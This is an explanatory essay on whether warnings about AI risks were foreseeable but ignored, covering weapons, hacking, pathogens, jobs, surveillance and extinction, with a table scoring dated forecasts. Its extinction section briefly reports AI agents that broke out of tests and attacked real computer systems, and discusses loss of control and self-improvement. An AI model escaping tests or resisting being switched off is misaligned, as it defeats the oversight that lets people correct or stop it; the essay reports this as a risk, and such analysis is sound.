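# Public and elite attention to AI risks, and why some are called foreseeable but ignored

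## What does it mean to call a risk foreseeable but ignored?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or picking out a face in a crowd. Scientists, officials and campaigners have warned for decades that such systems could do great harm. A common complaint is that these dangers are foreseeable but the people who could do something about them, from voters to presidents, ignore them. Most of the evidence on whether that is true comes from the United States.

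Five dangers come up most often. The first is new weapons. Armies can build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike, and hackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws in software. AI could also help someone with little training to design or produce a pathogen, a virus or bacterium that causes disease, and so start a pandemic. It could cause mass unemployment if machines take over paid work faster than people can find other work. It could make surveillance pervasive, since software can watch cameras and read messages on a scale that no force of human informers could match. And it could cause human extinction, the death of everyone. Most extinction scenarios involve a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. ("Existential risk" is a wider term, which also takes in other permanent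 catastrophes.)

### Belief, concern, priority and action

The word "ignored" does not distinguish between four responses that may be missing: believing that the risk is real, being concerned about it, ranking it above other problems, and acting on it. In polling, concern means only that people say they are worried when asked. Acting might mean changing one's vote or, for a minister, drafting a law. Each response can happen without the next. For example, someone who tells a pollster that AI surveillance worries her a great deal may still answer "rents" and "hospitals" when asked for the country's biggest problems.

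Political scientists use *salience* to mean how prominent an issue is in someone's mind compared with other issues. They usually measure it by asking people to name or rank problems. The *agenda* is the list of issues that the media, the public or a government is seriously attending to at a given time, and it is short because airtime and parliamentary time are limited. An issue's chances of reaching the agenda depend partly on its *frame*, a way of presenting it that emphasises some of its causes, victims and remedies over others. For example, facial recognition in a railway station can be framed as a policing tool or as a threat to privacy, and these frames can lead to different laws. *Elites* are legislators, officials, company leaders, senior journalists and leading researchers. Their attention counts for more than other people's because it shapes decisions directly.

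Max Bazerman, who studies decision making at Harvard, made similar distinctions for governments. In his *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), leaders who want to prevent a disaster have to recognize the threat, give it priority and mobilize resources against it, and failing at any one of these is enough to let the disaster happen. In his account of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Clinton administration had recognized the danger to aviation, since a commission under Vice President Gore had reported on it, but gave it too little priority, and the Bush administration then failed to recognize it. On climate change, he thought recognition was hardly the problem, because the science was public, but other business kept coming first. Interviewed for the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman asked whether leaders in such cases fail to notice a threat or notice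 it and fail to act, and thought the answer was often somewhere in the middle.

### Swans, rhinos and elephants

Much of the vocabulary for neglected warnings developed in response to Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007). Boyd's *Covid-19 was no black swan, but a paradigmatic black elephant* (2021) summarizes a black swan as an outlier that comes as a surprise, has a major effect, and attracts unwarranted explanations after the fact. Taleb reserved the term for unknown unknowns. He called extreme events that analysts can at least model "grey swans," according to *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*, an article from GARP, an association of risk managers. By Taleb's standard, a danger that people have been writing books about for decades cannot be a black swan, though the particular way it arrives might be.

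Michele Wucker, a policy analyst who used to report on Latin American debt, disliked that leaders could use Taleb's idea to say that nobody saw a disaster coming. She proposed the term *gray rhino* for a probable, high-impact threat that is visible but neglected. Her talk *Move Over, Black Swan* (2016) traces the term to Argentina. In 2001, about nine months before the country defaulted, a proposal was circulating on Wall Street for creditors to write off about 30 percent of its debt. Bankers phoned Wucker to say that everyone thought the write-down was necessary, but that they would be fired for saying so publicly. The write-down didn't happen, and the creditors lost more than 70 percent. A decade later, when Greece was in similar trouble, traders and bankers discussed a write-down openly, and private creditors agreed to one in time.

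The Greek half of the story matters to the definition, because a gray rhino leaves people a choice. Wucker contrasts it with the elephant in the room, which by convention nobody does anything about. In The China Project's *Gray rhinos and risk awareness in China and the U.S.* she complained that Western journalists had blurred the two: only *some* people neglect a gray rhino, and the others gain a large advantage. She also describes five stages in the response, which run from denial through muddling, diagnosis and panic to action, and a nasty trade-off between them. Early action is cheap and likely to work, but people seldom take it until the threat is close, when they choose badly. (AI did not figure among the five global policy rhinos she listed in 2016. Her top one was the fragmenting of the European Union.)

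Bazerman and Watkins coined the narrower term *predictable surprise* in 2004 for an event that catches an organization off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate the event and its consequences. Bazerman describes several other conditions that such disasters tend to share. The weakness is systemic and grows over time. Fixing it costs money now and brings benefits later, if at all, so people tend to leave things as they are. A small group with a strong interest in inaction lobbies harder than the many who would benefit from a remedy. A leader who prevents the disaster gets no credit, because the public never learns that it was coming.

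Bazerman requires leaders to have known less than the definition suggests. A surprise counts as predictable if it was clear that some large disaster was coming, even if the details were uncertain. He concedes that arguably no one could have known that terrorists would fly four airliners at New York and Washington. But he thinks it was enough that the US government knew that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, that hijackers had tried to turn an Air France plane into a missile in 1994, that a plot uncovered in 1995 involved seizing eleven American airliners, and that airport screening was lax. Critic Review's *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), an anonymous review of the 2004 book, objects that the book stretches the term by applying it to global warming, which is predictable but can hardly surprise anyone after decades of public discussion. The objection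 to the word is reasonable, and it also applies to several AI risks, where the warnings have been so public that "surprise" fits badly.

The term *black elephant* combines the black swan with the elephant in the room. Later writers mostly quote a 2009 definition by the inventor Vinay Gupta, which Postnormal Times' *Black Elephant* reproduces: an extremely likely event, widely predicted by experts, that people try to pass off as a black swan once it happens. Gupta probably didn't coin the term, because the earliest use in Word Spy's *black elephant*, an entry in a dictionary of new words, is also from 2009 and credits Lloyd Davis with coining it. Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, later took up the term in government circles. It is still used loosely; Word Spy defines a black elephant as an *unlikely* risk, the opposite of what Gupta wrote.

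Gupta's definition adds the excuse people make afterwards. Boyd, a New Zealand researcher, applies it to Covid-19. On 18 October 2019, when the first cases may already have been emerging, leaders from public and private organizations met in New York for an exercise about a coronavirus that kills 65 million people. Two years earlier, Boyd and a colleague had begun to model when a country should close its borders in a pandemic, and had asked New Zealand's Ministry of Health about funding. Officials told them that border closure would never be a policy option, but it became one of the country's main defences against Covid-19.

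### The Cassandra Coefficient

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former officials of the US National Security Council, shifted the focus from the event to the person who warns of it. The model for their book *Warnings* (2017) is Cassandra, the Trojan princess of Greek myth who foresaw disasters but could persuade nobody. The book recounts seven cases in which decision makers ignored a qualified expert's warning of a particular catastrophe, and the catastrophe then happened. From these cases, Clarke and Eddy derive the *Cassandra Coefficient*, a checklist for deciding which of today's warnings deserve a closer look. It groups about two dozen factors under four components, and the user rates each component from low to high.

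One component is the warning itself, including whether anything like the predicted event has happened before, whether it sounds outlandish or so large that people stop thinking about it, and whether any response would help. Another is the decision makers, who may lack the training to follow the argument, have a full agenda already, each assume the matter is somebody else's responsibility, or settle for a half-measure (which Clarke and Eddy call "satisficing", a term from economics). In Big Think's *Chicken Little or Cassandra?* Clarke illustrates the training problem with Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, brought formulas and charts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times to show that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, but the lawyers there could not follow his argument.

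The remaining components are the predictor and the critics. A likely Cassandra is a proven technical expert who argues from data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible for warning others. Such a person is often abrasive, which makes the warning easier to dismiss. The score rises if critics have money or reputation at stake, reject the warning without expertise of their own, or say that now is not the time.

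The checklist's items on overstretched officials and self-interested critics may explain why a true warning goes unheard, but cranks face the same obstacles. Only the predictor's expertise and data, along with parts of the first component, bear on whether the warning is true. *Book review*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, applies the checklist to Madoff, a case from the book. It scores the predictor high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low, which would have given Markopolos fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might well score the case differently, which is itself a weakness in a checklist meant to measure warnings.

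The current warnings that Clarke and Eddy examined in 2017 included one about AI. In an essay for the news site GeekWire, they asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI", was a modern Cassandra. Yudkowsky had told them that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity without malice because it had other uses for the same atoms. He said it might arrive in five, forty or sixty years, and that nobody knew which. He argued against a "wait and see" policy because by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to add safeguards.

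Much of this matches the checklist. The danger has no precedent and is as large as a danger can be, no international body could keep track of every project, and the predictor was, in their words, a "divisive figure". The essay leaves open whether he was right, and its comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned about its seals, makes the AI case look firmer than it was. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, sets out the differences. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the part they were worried about, there was a launch date, and there were managers whose job was to hear them, none of which was true of AI. Clarke and Eddy also overstated the expert support. They wrote that nearly every qualified scientist expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of machines improving themselves, within seventy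 years. Bayesian Investor replied that fewer than half did.

### Dangers without a precedent

Clarke and Eddy use the term "initial occurrence syndrome" for the habit of rejecting a forecast because nothing like it has happened before. Clarke's example on Big Think is the rise of Islamic State. One of their Cassandras warned the Obama administration that terrorists would seize territory in the Middle East, including cities of more than a million people. No terrorist group had ever run cities, and officials in Washington dismissed the forecast as exaggeration.

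One psychological reason for this habit is that people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall instances, so an event with no past instances seems less likely than it is. Bazerman adds that, for the same reason, leaders seldom spend money on a problem they have not experienced or seen vividly. Planners are as prone to this as voters. In a passage on the attack on Pearl Harbor, reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations" and a fixation on dangers that were familiar rather than likely.

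Engineers can reach the same result through a calculation that looks more respectable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, describes how organizations break a possible failure into a chain of component failures, assume each is unlikely, multiply the probabilities, and ignore the tiny product. This understates the risk if the components tend to fail together. The paper cites the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine of the 1980s, as a warning. Operators and regulators trusted its design so much that they discounted one incident after another while patients died. An organization can learn from incidents like these, but a pandemic strain or an extinction may allow no second attempt.

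### The trouble with hindsight

A serious objection to all of these terms is that a writer who looks backwards from a disaster will nearly always find somebody who predicted it. The writer won't find the equally confident predictions of disasters that never came, because nobody keeps them. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot biased writing in the news, defines *hindsight bias* in a text as presenting a known outcome as if it had been obvious beforehand. One sign it lists is quoting early warnings selectively while leaving out the uncertainty of the time.

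*Warnings* is open to this charge. One of its heroes foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. Bayesian Investor, who picks stocks for a living, objects that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about some company, and that he ignores most of them because their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones. Clarke and Eddy do briefly discuss failed alarms, such as the Y2K computer bug. *Future Beasts And Where to Find Them*, from the Singapore civil service magazine *Challenge*, lists the "red swan", the risk analyst Gordon Woo's name for a probable disaster that does not occur. Wucker also remarks that many people who say "I told you so" never gave a warning.

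It may have been foreseeable that AI would become dangerous in some respect but not when, which makes it harder to prove that people should have known. Even professional forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In mid-2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked a group of them how well the best AI model would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they predicted 12.7 percent, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely. The result was 50.3 percent, about four times the forecast.

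Selection of this kind is a reason to judge each warning by what people could know and do at the time. Four questions do most of the work:

1. Was the warning specific? It has to name a kind of harm and a route to it clearly enough that someone could later call it wrong. Dates and targets are too much to ask, as Bazerman's discussion of 2001 suggests.
2. Was it credible when it appeared? The evidence of that day counts, along with what equally qualified people were saying against it.
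3. Could decision makers have acted? Somebody needed both the authority and a measure with a fair chance of working. New Zealand could have studied border closure in 2017; it is less clear what any government could have done in 2017 about superintelligence, beyond paying for research.
4. Was the response out of proportion to the risk? The *response gap* is the difference, in time and in strength, between a credible warning and the policy that answers it. Some gap is normal, and only a disproportionate one amounts to neglect.

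### When little attention is enough

In principle, one can calculate whether a response to a risk is proportionate. Suppose advisers tell a government that there is a 1 percent chance, over the next ten years, of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a regional payment network and costs $2 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $2 billion, or $20 million. A protective scheme would cost $50 million and halve the chance of the attack, saving $10 million on average, so the government is right to turn it down. If the attack happens anyway, a journalist will find the advisers' memo and the refusal, and the case will look like a textbook gray rhino even though the decision was sound.

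If the same attack would instead cost $200 billion, halving a 1 percent chance of it would be worth $1 billion. That is twenty times the price of the scheme, so the same refusal would be negligent. The scheme would break even if the attack cost $10 billion.

Real cases depend on the same quantities, and people dispute them. Bazerman says that US airlines could have sealed every cockpit door before September 2001 for about $1 billion and prevented the attacks. The anonymous reviewer of his book put the full loss at nearly $50 billion but still defended the airlines' resistance to spending on security, arguing that nobody could reasonably have foreseen a loss equal to 41 simultaneous plane crashes. At those figures, sealing the doors was worth the money if the chance of such an attack during the years they stayed in use was above 1 in 50. Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether anyone in 2000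 should have put the chance that high.

Price's principle follows from the same calculation: the larger the possible loss, the smaller the probability that anyone can safely ignore. Because the whole human population is at stake, he argues, people who want to dismiss the risk of extinction need to be very sure they are right, far more so than people who want to investigate it. The standard objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the imagined loss is big enough, anyone can block anything by telling a sufficiently lurid story. Price accepts this in general but argues that it doesn't apply to AI, because leading scientists' probability estimates are far from tiny. That seems right, and it is enough to show that the risk deserves serious study. But choosing a policy also requires an estimate of how much a given measure would lower the chance of disaster,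 which we can't infer from the size of the loss.

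## Who warned of these dangers, and how have the warnings held up?

To guard against hindsight bias, a record of the warnings has to include those that proved wrong, along with the dates and exact harms people predicted. Many of the best-known warnings about AI had no date, and some of the dated ones were badly wrong.

### Weapons and hacking

In July 2015 AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Almost 3,000 specialists in AI and robotics signed it, including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. They thought such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, and that an arms race would follow if one major power built them. They also thought the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", on sale to terrorists and warlords,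 because making them requires no scarce materials.

The signatories were right that autonomous weapons were feasible. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones in 2020 that could attack without a link to an operator, although it did not establish that any of them had killed someone unaided. In Ukraine, both armies fly cheap drones whose software keeps them on course for a target after jamming cuts off the pilot. A person usually still picks the target, so these drones are less autonomous than the signatories feared, and the black market they warned of has been slower to appear. The dispute spread to AI companies in 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees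 sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then urged their companies to hold similar limits.

The fullest early forecast of misuse grew out of a workshop at Oxford in 2017. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Their argument about hacking was mostly about labour. A criminal who wants people's passwords can send one crude message to a million of them, or can study a single victim and write something convincing (spear phishing). Writing a convincing message to each of a million people takes too many hours of skilled work. If software does that work, criminals no longer have to choose, and more people can mount effective attacks, more often and against more targets. The group also expected criminals to imitate voices and automate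 hacking, and expected the attacks to be hard to trace.

Voice imitation came quickly, and in 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had used a cloned voice to trick a British energy firm into paying €220,000. Automated hacking took longer. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were running software that security testers use to probe networks on cheap AI models that anyone can download, or on illegally resold access to other models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. On 5 December the FBI added that campaigns using AI had been hitting government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. It named neither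 the victims nor the culprits, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so outsiders can't yet judge how large the campaigns are.

Brundage and colleagues were right about the mechanism but expected it too soon, since their five-year period ended in early 2023. When the University of Cambridge announced the report, it gave the period as the next decade, which fits better. They also expected novel attacks, but the NCSC has seen little novelty. The attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools are also easy to detect, at least for now.

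Officials who forecast closer to the event did better. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform hacking and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". On 3 November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in incidents to September, so part of what Horne predicted had already begun when he spoke. Horne blamed vulnerabilities that organizations had "tolerated for far too long", which is close to Wucker's definition of a gray rhino.

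### Pathogens

Most warnings about AI and biological weapons date from 2022 or later. That year Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use software to look for new medicines, reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that a program built to avoid toxic compounds could just as easily propose them. Their example was chemical, but biosecurity researchers soon raised the same concern about pathogens. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI kept improving as it had, there was a substantial risk that within two to three years it would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

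The first experiments were reassuring. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Christopher Mouton and colleagues at the RAND Corporation had teams plan a hypothetical attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts scored the plans for viability, and the two groups' scores showed no statistically significant difference.

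By 2025 the developers would no longer give that assurance for their own newest models. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological risk, also as a precaution, without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason. Anthropic kept the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

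Amodei's forecast of two to three years seems about right, though his own company did part of the assessment, and "cannot rule out" means only that the tests are no longer reassuring. The finding doesn't show that anyone has tried to carry out a biological attack with a model's help, and an attacker would also need materials and practical laboratory skill. In the summer of 2026, Amodei still described biological attacks as something that models could be "misused to carry out", as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

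### Jobs

Forecasts of mass unemployment have the longest record of failure. On 13 August 1949 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. A large corporation had asked Wiener whether it should go into automatic controls. He refused to advise it and instead told Reuther what he would have said. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) describes a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from instruments on the production line, send instructions to motors, and use further sensors to check what the motors had done. He predicted that mass production of such devices would lead to "the factory without employees", and that under existing management the unemployment "can only be disastrous".

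Wiener guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war drew workers into the army and manufacturers rushed to replace them. He suggested that the union either go into the business itself and keep the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea. Reuther was interested, but no joint plan came of it. Time reported that people had "pooh-poohed" Wiener as an alarmist. The New York Times commissioned an essay from him on the same theme in 1949, asked for repeated rewrites, and did not print it for more than sixty years, as Gizmodo recounts in *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*.

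Many factory workers did lose their jobs to automation. A passage quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* puts the first wave of losses at more than a million, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But total factory employment in the United States kept growing until 1979, and as Bailey points out in *Were the Luddites right?*, the mass unemployment never came. Wiener understood the machine very well but had no comparable theory of how the rest of the economy would respond when it displaced workers.

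The fear peaked again in the early 1960s. President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was full employment in an age of automation, and in 1964 a committee of scientists and activists told President Johnson that computers were breaking the link between jobs and income. Johnson appointed a national commission, which concluded in 1966 that technology eliminates jobs but not work. By 1969 American unemployment had fallen to about 3.5 percent.

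The Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, and an algorithm extended the labels to 702. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, not predicting how many jobs would be lost, though readers often took the figure as a forecast. It may be too high even as an estimate of capability, because people with the same job title do different tasks. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at individual workers' tasks instead and estimated 9 percent.

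The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower prediction in 2016. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would be better than them at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now reads some scans very well, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

Amodei's jobs forecast is more specific than any of these. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. In July 2026 almost 200 economists also warned that AI would displace workers (Nusca, 2026, *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement*).

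Some of the best current evidence comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. That pattern fits Amodei's emphasis on entry-level work. But 1.5 million is only about 1 percent of American payroll jobs, the pre-pandemic trend is a shaky baseline, and employers might have cut back on office hiring after 2022 for reasons other than AI.

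### Surveillance

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written one of the first chatbots, asked why the US Defense Department was paying for speech recognition research. He suspected that the main use would be listening to telephone calls, because the cost of human listeners had kept such monitoring small. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues extended the concern to automated analysis of mass-collected data in general, which they thought would matter most in authoritarian states but could also harm democracies.

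By 2019, governments were already using AI for surveillance and repression. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from the Chinese region of Xinjiang and found that it fed data to a central system that picked out people for investigation, in some cases for using too much electricity. The New York Times reported the same year that police in the city of Sanmenxia had used facial recognition 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies. His count covers lawful policing as well as repression, so it measures how widely the tools have spread, not how much harm they do. The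 tools have harmed people in democracies too. In January 2020, software matched Robert Williams's driving licence photograph to a blurred image of someone else, which led Detroit police to arrest him for a theft he had not committed.

### Extinction and loss of control

In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, took up the idea in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human ability, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

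Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how people might lose control of machines they had built. He rejected the popular assumption that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, and so must always stay under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to each feature of the board. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. People could in principle work out what such a machine was doing, but perhaps not until long after it had finished. If a machine acts faster than its operators can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

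He added that machines take instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. (He was more careful about dates. Friends of his expected a computer to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and Wiener declined to guess. A machine called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, which was 23 years later.)

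In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought someone would probably build it before 2000.

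The idea reached a mass audience slowly. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, with Stuart Russell, published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in the Independent. They expected autonomous weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term, and later, perhaps, machines that could repeatedly improve themselves. The question about AI would then be "whether it can be controlled at all". They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just reply that we would leave the lights on, yet the world was treating AI roughly that way. They could name only four institutes, all non-profits, that did serious research on the problem.

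After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, industry leaders began to sign warnings. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many researchers called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful systems, but executives from the major AI companies did not support the call. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed by the time it appeared. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors at Chinese universities, and Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited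 computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed. The statement's brevity helped to collect names, since signatories did not have to agree on how likely extinction was, when it might come or what to do about it.

Fewer lower-ranking employees spoke out at first. In June 2024, only 13 current and former staff signed a public letter that warned of grave risks to humanity and asked for more openness and room for criticism, as Verma and Tiku recount in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers*. The statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, drew about a hundred times as many signatures. It had 1,134 on the first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and passed 1,300 within weeks.

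The employees wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, though they did not ask for one now. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. Meta had stayed away in 2023. The statement does not use the word "extinction", although Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that "to survive, we must coordinate".

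It is too early to judge the prediction of extinction, but some of the steps towards it can be checked. Wiener's claim that machines would do things their operators did not foresee or stop in time looks sound, since both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken out of tests and attacked real computer systems. Good's date was wrong, but companies now report the beginnings of the self-improvement loop he predicted. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement was "happening faster than we thought". The later steps, in which such a system escapes all correction and kills everyone, are still supported only by argument.

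### Alarms that failed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The press called it too dangerous to release. OpenAI published it in stages, finishing in November, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was much weaker than later models, and automated spam and fake articles became common a few years afterwards, when people had better programs. OpenAI correctly predicted the kind of harm but was wrong to expect it from GPT-2, and that mistake delayed the full version's release by about nine months.

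The 2024 elections, held in countries with about half the world's population, caused greater alarm. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen manipulated video and targeted propaganda, and by January 2024 many commentators expected a flood of *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI). That month the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation first among the dangers of the next two years, and a political consultant used an imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls to discourage thousands of New Hampshire voters from voting in the primary.

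The predicted flood of AI election disinformation did not occur. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta said AI content accounted for less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

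Counts of viral fakes can miss what people share privately. Platforms and election officials had also prepared for trouble, and acting on a warning can prevent what it predicts. Still, the people who expected AI to swamp that year's elections were wrong. They made a mistake similar to Wiener's about jobs, because they knew what the technology could produce and took its effect for granted.

### What the dated forecasts suggest

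Several of these predictions came with a deadline, or something close to one.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener (1949): unemployment crisis | 1959–69 | Wrong |
| Wiener's friends (1960): master-level chess | 1970–85 | Right |
| Good (1965): machine superior to people at every intellectual task | 2000 | Wrong |
| Open letter (2015): autonomous weapons feasible | "Years, not decades" | Right |
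| Hinton (2016): no need to train radiologists | 2021–26 | Wrong |
| Brundage and colleagues (2018): AI makes hacking cheaper and more widespread | 2023 | Right, but late |
| Amodei (2023): AI enables many more people to attack with pathogens | 2025–26 | Unclear |
| Various (2024): deepfakes swamp elections | 2024 | Wrong |
| Amodei (2025): unemployment of 10–20 percent | 2026–30 | Open |
| Five Eyes (2026): AI transforms hacking | Within months | Right |

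Eight of the ten warnings have a clear outcome, and four of those were right, one of them late. That 50 percent hit rate doesn't apply to AI warnings in general, because these are famous cases rather than a random sample, and forgotten warnings were probably right less often.

The warnings that proved right all concern what machines would be able to do, or what attackers would immediately do with them. Three of the four that proved wrong concern how a whole society would respond, in its labour market, its hospitals or its elections. The fourth, Good's, was wrong because he expected the machine itself too soon. A warning that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous therefore deserves more trust than a warning about what will follow. The extinction argument depends on both kinds of claim, because it assumes that machines will become very capable and that people will fail to keep control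 of them. The warners have a fairly good record on the first claim and hardly any record on the second.

A warning that is only half right may still be worth acting on, depending on how much harm a false alarm would do. Delaying GPT-2 did little harm, but the harm would have been enormous if Reuther had persuaded Congress to suppress computer control in 1949.

### Are the warnings hype?

Many recent warnings come from people who sell AI, and critics have suspected their motives from the start. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, wrote in March 2023 that for someone in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes him and the writer Alex Kantrowitz, who saw a possible link between the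 warning campaign and the executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for rules and then helped write them. Elon Musk's conduct added to the suspicion, since he was reportedly backing a competitor to ChatGPT soon after the letter calling for a pause.

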